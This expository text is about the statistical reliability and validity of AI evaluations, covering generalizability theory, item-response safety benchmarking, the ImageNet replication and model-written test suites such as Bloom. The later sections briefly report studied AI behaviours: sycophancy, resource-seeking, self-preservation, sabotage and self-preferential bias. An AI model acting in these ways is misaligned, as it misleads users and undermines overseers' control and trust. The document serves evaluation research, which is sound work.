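Alpha can also hide poor measurement of the models that matter most. Truong and Koyejo describe a benchmark with an overall alpha of 0.92 whose reliability for frontier models is below 0.80, because nearly all the items are too easy for them. A refusal test full of crude requests would have the same weakness for well-trained models. But the correlations behind alpha are good at exposing faulty items. An item that models with high totals tend to fail may have a wrong answer key or a scoring bug. Truong and Koyejo report that, in such checks on nine benchmarks, up to 84 per cent of the 50 most suspicious items were faulty.

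### Rankings and rates

Split-half correlations and alpha reflect the order and spacing of models' scores, but not their level. If four models score 98, 95, 92 and 85 per cent on one test set and 86, 83, 80 and 73 per cent on another, the correlation between the sets is perfect. But with a pass mark of 90 per cent, three models pass on the first set and none pass on the second.

Two test sets can also agree on rates but not on rankings. If four models all have true refusal rates between 96 and 97 per cent, two sets of 400 prompts will give each model nearly the same rate, but chance will largely determine the order. A team choosing between models needs consistent rankings, while a team with a release threshold needs consistent rates. An evaluator comparing test sets should therefore report the average difference in rates as well as the correlation.

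Rankings are often easier to establish, because models tend to score low on the same items. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each item and computing the standard error of those differences. If the two models' item scores are equally variable and correlate 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. This works only when both models answer the same items, so it doesn't help a team comparing one model's scores on two different test sets.

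### Splitting the variance by facet

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) derives both clustered and paired standard errors from one random-effects model, though the clustered case requires an extra assumption. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, uses the same kind of model to divide the variance in scores among several facets at once. The evaluator first estimates the size of each variance component in a generalizability study, then uses these estimates in a decision study to predict how reliable other designs would be.

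In an invented example, several generators each write several test sets, and a group of models takes all of them. The variance has four components:

- Differences between models that hold whoever writes the items account for 0.50.
- Model-by-generator variance is 0.30, because some models do better on one generator's items than on another's.
- Model-by-set variance, which is peculiar to individual sets from the same generator, is 0.05.
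- The residual, including chance in the replies and verdicts, is 0.15.

The generalizability coefficient is the variance that counts as signal divided by the total variance of the averaged scores. If the team averages three sets from one generator, the last two components together shrink to 0.20/3, or 0.067. The model-by-generator component stays at 0.30 because all three sets share it. The total variance is 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.067 = 0.867.

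Whether the 0.30 counts as signal or error depends on the team's claim. If the claim covers only items from this generator, the team treats the generator as fixed, and the 0.30 is part of the signal. If the claim also covers other generators, the team treats the generator as a random facet, and the 0.30 is error.

| Design | Claim covers | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Three sets from one generator | That generator only | 0.80/0.867 = 0.92 |
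| Three sets from one generator | Other generators too | 0.50/0.867 = 0.58 |
| Unlimited sets from one generator | Other generators too | 0.50/0.80 = 0.625 |
| One set from each of two generators | Other generators too | 0.50/0.75 = 0.67 |
| One set from each of three generators | Other generators too | 0.50/0.667 = 0.75 |

The first two rows describe the same scores. For the wider claim, two sets from two generators are better than any number from one, and drawing three sets from three generators instead of one raises the coefficient from 0.58 to 0.75. A team with only one generator can calculate the 0.92 but not the 0.58, because its data show a stable variance of 0.80 between models and can't separate the 0.50 from the 0.30.

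These coefficients concern rankings. If one generator's items are equally harder for every model, the models' rates change but their order doesn't. A second coefficient, called dependability, counts such shifts as error. Adding a variance of 0.20 for the generators' overall difficulty would reduce the coefficient in the last row to 0.50/0.733, or 0.68.

Anand found the same kind of ceiling for judges, using data from 42 systems (14 language models, each with three prompt configurations) and nine judges. With a single judge, adding items cannot raise the coefficient above the system variance divided by the sum of the system and system-by-judge variances. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, this limit was 0.60 when all nine judges counted as acceptable and 0.80 when only the six current ones did. The coefficient therefore depends on which judges the evaluator would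 accept. It depends on the choice of acceptable generators in the same way, so the evaluator has to say who else might reasonably have written the items.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated data in which three language models grade 120 pieces of writing under four wordings of one rubric. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agree at 0.93. When models and wordings count as sources of error, the coefficient for one rating is 0.74 and the dependability is 0.67. Kishore also shows that such estimates can be rough when a facet has few levels. The 95 per cent interval for the variance in the three graders' severity runs from 0.02 to 4.1, so a team with three generators should treat its own variance components as rough estimates.

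Spreading the test over more facets can still miss a bias that all the graders share. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into every grader's scores. Averaging over all three graders and four wordings gave a coefficient of 0.93 and good agreement with human raters. Neither check revealed the preference, because everything the graders had in common counted as signal. In the invented example, the 0.50 would likewise include any artefact that all the generators share.

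### Safety rankings from a handful of items

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, asked how many items a safety benchmark needs if the aim is to rank models as the full benchmark does. Item response theory gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the item separates safer from less safe models. The probability of a safe reply is

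P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

An item is most informative when its discrimination is high and the model is about equally likely to pass or fail. After each reply, an adaptive test updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative remaining item.

The researchers applied this method to six benchmarks. They estimated the item parameters on one group of models and tested the method on ten others, repeating this over 70 to 100 random splits of the models. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items in the version they used, six items chosen for each model produced a ranking that correlated 0.91 with the full one, compared with 0.73 for six random items. The adaptive test needed 51 of 1,000 items to exceed a correlation of 0.90 on Anthropic's red-team prompts, and 78 of 1,273 on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Fixed subsets given to every model did nearly as well on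 most benchmarks. But on HarmBench, random items worked as well as chosen ones, and on SafetyBench the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 after 3,000 items, while about 556 random items reached 0.90.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch of the UK AI Security Institute saves effort differently, by repeating an item only until the estimate is precise enough. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten repetitions, this cut the number of planned trials by 57 to 97 per cent and led to the same overall conclusions.

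Savings on this scale would let evaluators test more often or cover more risks. The results are evidence of reliability, because in both cases success means matching the result of the full test. Spagliardi and colleagues define agreement as the rank correlation between scores on the subset and scores on the whole benchmark, both computed from the same replies and verdicts. If the judge mistakes apologies for refusals, the full ranking is wrong and a good subset reproduces the error. Selecting items could even concentrate the error, because the items on which apologetic models gain the most would separate models sharply and look highly informative. Six items also cannot cover AIR-Bench's 314 risk categories, so a model with one dangerous weakness could keep its rank without being tested on it.

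Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may not be a single trait and that their item parameters hold only for the models they tested. The adaptive method they modified included a validity check that compared results across benchmarks of the same ability. They considered this check ill-posed for safety because the safety benchmarks target different kinds of harm.

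## What agreement between test sets can and cannot show

Suppose a team tests a group of models on two batches of refusal prompts made from the same recipe, and the scores on the two batches correlate at 0.90. The team can't tell from that number alone how closely either batch's scores track the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. Even under simple assumptions, the correlation between a batch's scores and that tendency could be anything from 0 to 0.95.

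### A score in four parts

A model's true score on a test is the construct plus a bias, T = C + B. With several test sets, it helps to separate the errors that all of them share from the errors peculiar to one. A model's score on one set is then

X = C + B + S + E

Here C is the construct and B is the shared artefact, which is any other influence on all the sets, such as a model's response to blunt words that appear throughout. S is the set-specific part, which might come from three prompts about a scam that one model happens to have learned well. E is noise, the chance variation in replies and verdicts.

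Assume for now that the four parts are uncorrelated across models and that their variances (Vc, Vb, Vs and Ve) are the same for every set. The total variance V is their sum. Two sets have C and B in common but not S or E, so their scores have a covariance of Vc + Vb. Dividing by V gives

correlation between two sets = (Vc + Vb) / V

A set and the construct have only C in common, so their covariance is Vc. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √V and √Vc, gives

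correlation between a set and the construct = √(Vc / V)

In each row of the table below, V is 1, and the set-specific part and the noise together account for 0.1 of it.

| Vc | Vb | Two sets correlate | One set correlates with the construct | Average of unlimited sets correlates with the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
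| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.90 is consistent with any of these rows, and testing on more sets from the same recipe won't show which one applies. Averaging an unlimited number of sets removes S and E, which reduces the total variance from 1 to Vc + Vb, but B stays in full. In the third row, the correlation with the construct therefore rises only from √0.2 = 0.45 for a single set to √(0.2/0.9) = 0.47 for the average.

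A different recipe can separate the rows. If its artefact is unrelated to the first one, scores from the two recipes share only C and correlate at Vc/V. In the third row that correlation is 0.20, and the difference between 0.90 and 0.20 is the proportion of variance due to the shared artefact. (Generalizability theory makes the same separation by treating the generator as a facet.) If the two recipes share part of an artefact, that part is counted as construct variance, so 0.20 would overstate the construct's share.

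The assumption that C and B are uncorrelated could be wrong in either direction. Perhaps careful developers produce models that refuse harmful requests more reliably and also react more strongly to blunt words. If C and B correlate 0.5 in the third row, a set's correlation with the construct rises from 0.45 to 0.74, because the artefact now tracks the construct too. A developer who trains a model on bluntly worded prompts could end that association, and the increase would then disappear. If C and B correlate −0.5, a set's correlation with the construct drops to 0.04. The two sets would still correlate with each other at 0.93 if the association is positive and 0.84 if it is negative.

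### Errors that affect every model equally

An artefact that adds the same amount to every model's score has no variance, so it does not affect the result of either formula. If a judge counts apologies as refusals and this adds five points to every model's score, the models are still ranked correctly, but every rate is five points too high. Neither the correlation between batches nor the similarity of the rates would reveal the error, because all the batches contain it.

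This is the best case for a biased test, but it is not safe to assume. In *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), seven small open models answered original and reworded questions from eight benchmark tasks. Rewording raised some models' scores and lowered others', and the direction also depended on the task. Scores varied by 10 to 50 percentage points across natural phrasings. On one task, the smaller of two Gemma models scored higher with the original wording, while the larger one scored higher with the new wording.

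### How much agreement should change an evaluator's mind

Bayes' rule puts the same argument in terms of belief. Call a test valid if its scores follow the construct closely enough for the team's claim. Then

P(valid | agree) = P(agree | valid) P(valid) / [P(agree | valid) P(valid) + P(agree | invalid) P(invalid)]

Suppose the team starts with a 0.5 probability that its test is valid, and expects a valid test to agree with a second set 95 per cent of the time. How far agreement raises that probability depends on how often an invalid test would also agree. Suppose an invalid test is one where the models are reacting to blunt wording. If the second set comes from the same recipe, an invalid test might agree with it 90 per cent of the time, and agreement raises the probability of validity only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 0.51. If the second set comes from moderation logs, where people seldom use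 such words, an invalid test might agree only 20 per cent of the time, and agreement raises the probability to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 0.83.

The team might never reach 0.83 by adding batches from the old recipe. Once two batches have agreed because of the same artefact, a third will almost certainly agree too, whether or not the test is valid. Even if every further batch counted as fresh evidence, the team would need 29 agreements in a row to reach 0.83.

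These probabilities are judgements, but the team can make them less arbitrary by writing down specific rival explanations for its score. For each one, it can ask whether the second set would give the same result if that explanation were true. If the answer is always yes, running the second set does little except reduce noise.

Disagreement needs the same treatment.

| Second set | P(agree, if valid) | P(agree, if invalid) | Probability of validity after agreement | After disagreement |
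|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Different recipe, known to be sound | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Different recipe, itself doubtful | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Batches of test prompts made with the same recipe are more informative when their results disagree than when they agree. If their scores differ by more than sampling error can explain, something the team thought it had held constant has changed. For example, the provider may have updated the model that writes the prompts, or the first batch may have leaked into training data.

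When the second test is built with a different recipe, a disagreement can be close to decisive, but only if the team trusts that test. The third row is more usual, because the new test may have faults of its own. The team can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If it rewrites the same 300 requests in the vocabulary of real users and changes nothing else, a drop from 94 to 71 per cent points to the wording. If it also changes the judge and the topics, the same drop could have several causes.

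### Varied evidence in the philosophy of science

Philosophers of science call a result robust if it survives a change of method. William Wimsatt, whose 1981 paper on robustness is a standard reference, held that we have good reason to trust what we can detect in several independent ways, because independent methods are unlikely to fail in the same way. He also warned that robustness can be an illusion. In one of his examples, several mathematical models all indicated that natural selection between groups of organisms is a weak force. The biologist Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that worked against group selection. One was that migrants from all groups mix in a single pool before forming new groups.

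Most philosophers would accept that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. In the early 2000s, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann surprised them with a Bayesian model in which varied evidence sometimes confirms less. Claveau and Grenier explain in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this result assumes an unreliable source gives positive or negative reports at random.

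In a simplified version, a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5. Each source has a 10 per cent chance of being reliable, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it gives a positive report 30 per cent of the time, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Two positive reports from independent sources raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.65, but two from the same source raise it to 0.69. A source that reports at random seldom gives two positive reports, so two from the same source suggest that it is reliable.

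Claveau (2013) objected in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that unreliable sources are often systematically biased. If the unreliable source in the example has a 30 per cent chance of always being positive and a 70 per cent chance of always being negative, two positive reports from it raise the probability only to 0.58, the same as one report would, because the second always matches the first. Two independent sources still give 0.65, so variety helps again.

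Both models apply to AI testing. A judge that makes erratic mistakes is like the random source, and consistent results over reruns are a reason to trust it a little more. A recipe for generating test items that has a built-in artefact is like the biased source, and a regenerated batch is like a second report from that source.

Claveau and Grenier extended the biased-source model to cases where reports concern different consequences of the hypothesis. When they compared fully shared with fully independent sources, independence always strengthened the confirmation. Testing different consequences did not always strengthen it, even when the sources were probably reliable. Suppose a source is 90 per cent likely to be reliable and, if it isn't, is equally likely to be always positive or always negative. Each of two consequences has a 60 per cent chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and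 a 1 per cent chance if it is false. Two positive reports from this source about the same consequence raise the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.91, but one positive report about each raises it to only 0.88. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences occur only 36 per cent of the time, so positive reports about both make it more likely that the source is biased.

A safety team might use one program to score a model on ten unrelated categories of harm and find no failures in any of them. If even good models usually fail in at least one category, that result is a reason to check the program.

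Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. *Variety of Evidence* (2020), which measures variety by entropy, is more favourable to the thesis, which holds in many of the paper's models but not all.

Jonah Schupbach's account is the most useful for choosing a second test set. He counts a new method as relevantly different if it could rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. When the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that the particles were alive. More pollen would have jiggled whether or not this was true, but Brown saw the same motion in particles of inorganic matter, which eliminated that explanation. On this account, 50 old prompts with the word "illegal" removed may add much more variety than a thousand new prompts made the same way as the old ones, which may add none.

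### The re-creation of ImageNet

The best-known attempt to regenerate a test set comes from computer vision. Researchers had tested image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images, for about ten years. Because they all tuned their systems on the same test images, many suspected that the scores partly reflected adaptation to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected images uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, gave crowdworkers much the same task as before, and selected 10,000 images.

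Accuracy on the new ImageNet test set was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original, and sampling error could explain only about one point of that. On CIFAR-10 the drop was 3 to 15 points. The order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent on ImageNet and stayed in 64th place. The top model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent and ranked third, though its score matched the new leader's to one decimal place.

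The disagreement between the old and new test sets was informative because the rival explanations predicted different patterns. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newer models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones. Instead, each percentage point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.69 points for CIFAR-10, so the more accurate models lost less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

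They also showed that the rates depended heavily on how they selected images. An image's selection frequency is the share of crowdworkers who pick it as an example of its label. From the same pool of images, the researchers built one set that matched the original test set's selection frequencies, one that took any image with a frequency of at least 0.7, and one that took the most frequently selected images. Average accuracy on these sets was, respectively, 11.8 points lower, 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher than on the original. This 14-point spread is about as large as the entire range of accuracy among the newer networks they tested.

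To illustrate how scores can move so far while the order stays put, the researchers gave each image a difficulty and each model a skill s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Harder images raise μ and lower every model's accuracy, but a model with more skill always stays ahead. This is the equal bias from earlier, except that strong and weak models need not lose the same number of percentage points. Recht and colleagues do not offer it as the true explanation. It also assumes what a validity study would have to show, namely that models differ in only one respect. "Skill" here covers anything that helps with such photographs, which could include recognising a fish by the hands of the angler holding it.

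A year later, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the ImageNet drop to the matching step. Recht and colleagues had estimated selection frequencies from about ten workers per image, so chance affected each estimate. The Flickr candidates were generally less clear than the original images, which had already passed a filter. A candidate with eight votes out of ten was therefore more likely than an original with the same count to be a mediocre image that had received extra votes by chance. In a simplified model of the process with ten workers per image, 71 per cent of the new set has the intended clarity, and the other 29 per cent is no clearer than the unfiltered pool.

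Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the old images and 80.7 per cent for the new ones, whereas the original measurements had put the new ones slightly ahead, at 73 per cent to 71. After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Before the correction, each additional point of accuracy on the old set corresponded to an estimated 1.13 points on the new one; afterwards, it corresponded to 1.01. The lead of better models was therefore no longer clearly larger on the new images, but there was still no sign that they had lost more accuracy than the others.

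Safety teams can make the same mistake. If a team asks a model to rate how harmful candidate prompts are, then keeps those whose ratings match the old set's, errors in the ratings can make the new set more or less harmful than the old one. The refusal rate will then change even though the models being tested have not.

### The case for trusting rankings

In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt concludes from this history that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, but rankings do to a surprising degree. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the ImageNet ranking carries over to many other datasets.

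Hardt's best evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch, and the ranking came out the same. This is far stronger evidence than agreement between two test sets built the same way. A ranking that was an artefact of ImageNet's photographs or labels would be unlikely to recur on such a different dataset, so P(agree | invalid) is low. If rankings are this stable, an imperfect test may be good enough for a team that only has to choose between two models.

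Similar evidence exists for test sets written by language models. *SHELF* (2026), a synthetic benchmark for library cataloguing, ranks 24 embedding models (which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and sorting) much as two collections of natural texts do. The two natural collections agree more closely with each other (0.958) than with *SHELF*, though the difference may be due to chance.

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) went further and tried to re-create part of an established benchmark automatically. Its system writes questions from any documents, checks that the text supports each answer, and removes near-duplicates. From a few Wikipedia pages per subject, it produced new versions of seven subjects from the general-knowledge test MMLU for under $15. The researchers tested eight language models on both versions. The new questions were harder overall, but ranking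 the models by average score gave the same order on both versions, a rank correlation of 1.00. If that held generally, a team could quickly replace a leaked or outdated test and still rank models in the same order.

The individual results make the perfect correlation less impressive. The models in second, third and fourth place on the new questions are within 0.6 points of one another, and each average has a standard error of about one point, so their order could easily have been different. The averages printed in the paper's table also don't match its individual results. The printed averages would give a correlation of 0.93, while averages recalculated from the individual results give 1.00.

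Across all 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation between scores on the old and new questions is only 0.30, but much of the mismatch arises because some subjects became much harder and others easier. In social science, for example, every model lost between 24 and 42 points, yet the models' rankings on the two sets correlate at 0.88.

A more serious problem is that the same ranking appears across subjects. The eight models' results on the new international law questions have a correlation of 0.98 with their results on the old law questions, but also 0.98 with their results on the old nutrition questions. The new nutrition questions distinguish the subjects better, with correlations of 0.93 for old nutrition and 0.83 for old law. The models range from the small Llama 2 of 2023 to the largest Qwen 2.5 of 2024, and almost any test of knowledge would put them in roughly this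 order. The result is evidence of validity only if MMLU was valid to begin with and the match reflects knowledge of each subject, not general ability. Using the method to choose a model also requires that it can separate models that are close together.

Hardt's argument holds only if the models have had comparable preparation. Researchers trained the ImageNot classifiers from scratch on the same data, but language models train on huge text collections that outsiders can't inspect, and one may have seen far more material like the test than another. Hardt compares this to a weaker student who has crammed for the exam. His remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports the diagnosis. Language models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, differed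 at first but became much more consistent after every model had the same kind of preparation. In a safety test, this remedy could destroy the behavior the team wants to measure, because training a model on refusal prompts changes how it refuses.

Hardt also says that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking. Adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the top models. Safety scores that combine many kinds of harm could have the same problem if they depend on how models rank in each category.

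Agreement among many benchmarks can reflect a shared artefact instead of the intended construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives the argument for combining benchmarks, which is that any one may have errors but many separate measurements should together give a better estimate. The thesis also shows, however, that the factor researchers extract from many benchmarks is often a stand-in for model size. If the intended construct is mathematical reasoning, size is an artefact, and even benchmarks with entirely different authors can share it.

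*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) tests for this by giving 29 models translated versions of MMLU and exams originally written in the target languages. It checks whether the two rank the models alike, then whether the translated scores improve predictions that already account for model size and language proficiency. A safety team can do the same with refusal scores. If those scores predict nothing beyond what size and general ability already predict, agreement between refusal tests is no evidence that the tests measure refusal.

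## Test sets written by the same model

Language models write test items faster and more cheaply than people do, so the second test set in a safety evaluation often comes from the same model as the first. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* is an early large-scale example of model-written tests. Ethan Perez and colleagues generated 154 datasets, some by just telling a language model to write yes/no questions and others through several stages of writing and filtering. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer and to express a desire to acquire resources. Crowdworkers rated the items as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels.

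Ratings like these cover one item at a time. A crowdworker can tell whether a question about being shut down is relevant to self-preservation, but not whether the rest of the set repeats the same situation. Patterns in a model's writing show only across many items, and they recur whenever it writes a new set.

### From a description to a conversation

Bloom, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, automates the whole process. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) explain that the evaluator supplies a seed, a configuration file with a description of the behaviour, optional example transcripts and a choice of models. One of their seeds describes delusional sycophancy, in which a model validates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality. Bloom then runs in four stages.

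In the understanding stage, a model reads the description and writes its own account of what the behaviour is, how it appears and why it matters. Later stages reuse this account. If it focuses on users who think they have made a great scientific discovery and omits users who think their neighbours are spying on them, every test suite built from it will probably have the same gap.

In the ideation stage, a model invents the scenarios, including the situation, the user and the instructions that the tested model receives. The settings it produces most often enter the test set at this stage. Gupta and colleagues tested self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour its own work when acting as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.1 generated scenarios without examples, it drifted towards a format of its own. In one scenario, the tested model had to rank three anonymous research abstracts in computational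 linguistics, one of which described a training method like Claude's. The researchers considered this format valid too, but it elicited the bias less reliably than the one in their examples.

A diversity setting controls how many of the scenarios are distinct. At 0.2, a suite of 50 contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each. An evaluator should therefore treat each scenario and its variations as one cluster when calculating standard errors.

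In the rollout stage, a model plays the user and makes up the output of any tools, adapting to the tested model's replies. Its style determines how politely the user writes, how much they reveal and how hard they push. A model that has learned to avoid harmful content may also refuse to write or act out the worst scenarios. Bloom passes on the account from the first stage partly to prevent this. Refusals are easy to count, but a toned-down scenario stays in the suite and makes the test milder without anyone noticing.

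In the judgment stage, another model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7. The judge can also rate how realistic each conversation is, and the evaluator can discard those rated as artificial. This filter removes some bad items, but it also makes the suite conform to what one model rates as realistic user conversation.

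### Three suites from one seed

Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, self-preservation, self-preferential bias and sabotage under instruction. For each combination of model and behaviour, they generated three suites of 100 conversations, using Opus 4.1 at every stage. Elicitation rates generally varied little between suites.

This suggests that a score depends little on which particular scenarios Opus 4.1 wrote. But Opus 4.1 filled every role in all three suites, so any bias it has would recur in each.

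The researchers also used model organisms in a test that could have exposed an invalid measure. A model organism is a model that researchers train or prompt to have a known trait so they can check whether a test detects it. Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten quirks, such as flattering users, defending the moral worth of inanimate objects, or becoming increasingly peppy as a conversation goes on. They then compared each organism with the same model without the prompt, using three suites of 50 conversations for each. The judge did not see the part of the prompt that described the quirk.

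Bloom clearly separated the model organism from the ordinary model for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, but this was not a fault of the test, because the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the organism did.

If Bloom's scores had reflected only some unrelated artefact, the organisms and the ordinary models should have scored about the same. The result is therefore better evidence of validity than agreement between suites. But the researchers used the same description to prompt each organism and to seed its test. If a description of flattery left out subtle forms, such as playing down a serious flaw in a business plan, the organism might not show them and the test might not cover them, but the two would still match. An organism instructed to flatter is also easy to detect, so detecting it doesn't show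 that Bloom can rank two ordinary models that differ slightly.

### Changing the writer or the simulated user

Gupta and colleagues also replaced the model at one stage while keeping the others fixed. In the first experiment, four models each wrote 100 scenarios for a test of political bias. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote questions that asked for an opinion, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 tended to write questions about policy. Grok 4 wrote the most questions with a strong Democratic slant, Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant, and almost all of GPT-5's were neutral. A chat model could be even-handed on neutral policy questions but biased when a user is angry, so its score may depend on which model wrote the test.

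Small changes to the instructions had similar effects. Adding two politically charged examples, one from each side, made the questions more charged in both directions. Giving the model web access and suggesting that it look at the two parties' platforms made the questions neutral and heavily focused on policy.

In the second experiment, four models played the user in the same 50 scenarios for each of three quirks, and Opus 4.1 judged all the conversations. For the quirk of increasing pep, the organism scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model with three of the simulated users, but only 1 point higher with GPT-5. A team that always used GPT-5 as the user could have found a difference of about 1 point in every suite it ran and concluded that the quirk was weak.

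Rankings were more stable than scores, but only when certain settings were changed. Gupta and colleagues ranked four Claude models by self-preferential bias and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation and 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the evaluator model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased in nearly every configuration, so that finding is more reliable than the order of the other three. Bloom also reproduced the ranking from an earlier Anthropic test of the same models, but with examples that copied the earlier test's format.

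In research on AI agents, scores also vary with the simulated user. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with different simulated users and found average rewards from 0.644 to 0.796.

Two simulated users can also lead to the same agent score without both being realistic. On the telecom tasks in *UserProxyBench*, the agent earned a reward of 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the user, although the benchmark rated their performance as users at 0.474 and 0.737. The most common fault, revealing information too early, changed the agent's pass rate by only 0.04, so it would be hard to detect by comparing rewards.

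### Models tested on their own questions

A generated test may favour the model that wrote it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, call this self-bias. Because some tests are harder than others, they first divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. This gives the model's relative performance. Then

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test

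If a model scores 66 per cent on a test it wrote and the group averages 60, its relative performance is 1.10. If it scores 50 per cent on a human-written test, the same as the group average, its relative performance on that test is 1.00. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. Across seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

Yuan and colleagues tested the possible causes one at a time. When a model reworded human-written mathematics questions, its relative performance rose by 0.021, which they attribute to style. When the model chose the questions but OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reworded and answered them, the rise was 0.025. When the model supplied the answer key for human-written questions, the rise was 0.092. The main cause was therefore wrong answers in the key, which a model tends to repeat when it takes the test.

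Behavioural safety tests often have no answer key. Unless the same model also judges the replies, the largest source of self-bias may therefore not apply, which would leave the smaller effects of style and subject matter.

Yuan and colleagues also compared adding items with adding generators. When they simply pooled the generators' items, increasing the number of items per subtask from 50 to 200 left self-bias at about 0.021. Increasing the number of generators from three to seven, with the total number of items fixed, reduced self-bias from 0.031 to 0.008 and raised the correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.909 to 0.937. Generalizability theory predicts this pattern.

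The full method, SILENCER, has the generators share lists of topics, reword one another's questions and check one another's answers. In mathematics, these steps reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Pooling the generators' items then lowered it to 0.022, and giving more weight to generators whose results agree with the pool lowered it to 0.014. Weighting works well if each generator has a different bias, but if most of them share an error, any generator without it loses weight.

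Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied self-bias in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, and all three models translated them into English. When one model both wrote the texts and scored the translations, it ranked itself first. When an independent metric scored the translations, self-bias was smaller but did not disappear.

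The researchers had asked for a variety of topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts still resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts. All three models showed less self-bias with the most varied quarter of the texts than with the least varied quarter.

In a second task, the models wrote and judged chat prompts. Xu and colleagues describe self-bias for English prompts as near zero, which matches their figures for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005). Negative numbers mean that a model ranks itself more favourably than its peers do. But GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.205 in English, about the same as its −0.218 in Bemba. A team generating tests in English therefore can't assume that its generator is free of self-bias.

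### Valid items that are too easy

Generated items can be correct and relevant and still make a worse test. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to re-create parts of two reading tests, CondaQA (on negation) and DROP (on quantities). After they had refined the prompts several times, 73 per cent of the generated CondaQA questions and 89 per cent of the generated DROP questions met the original guidelines. Researchers who compared generated and human-written items often preferred the generated ones, apparently because these were simpler and followed the guidelines more closely.

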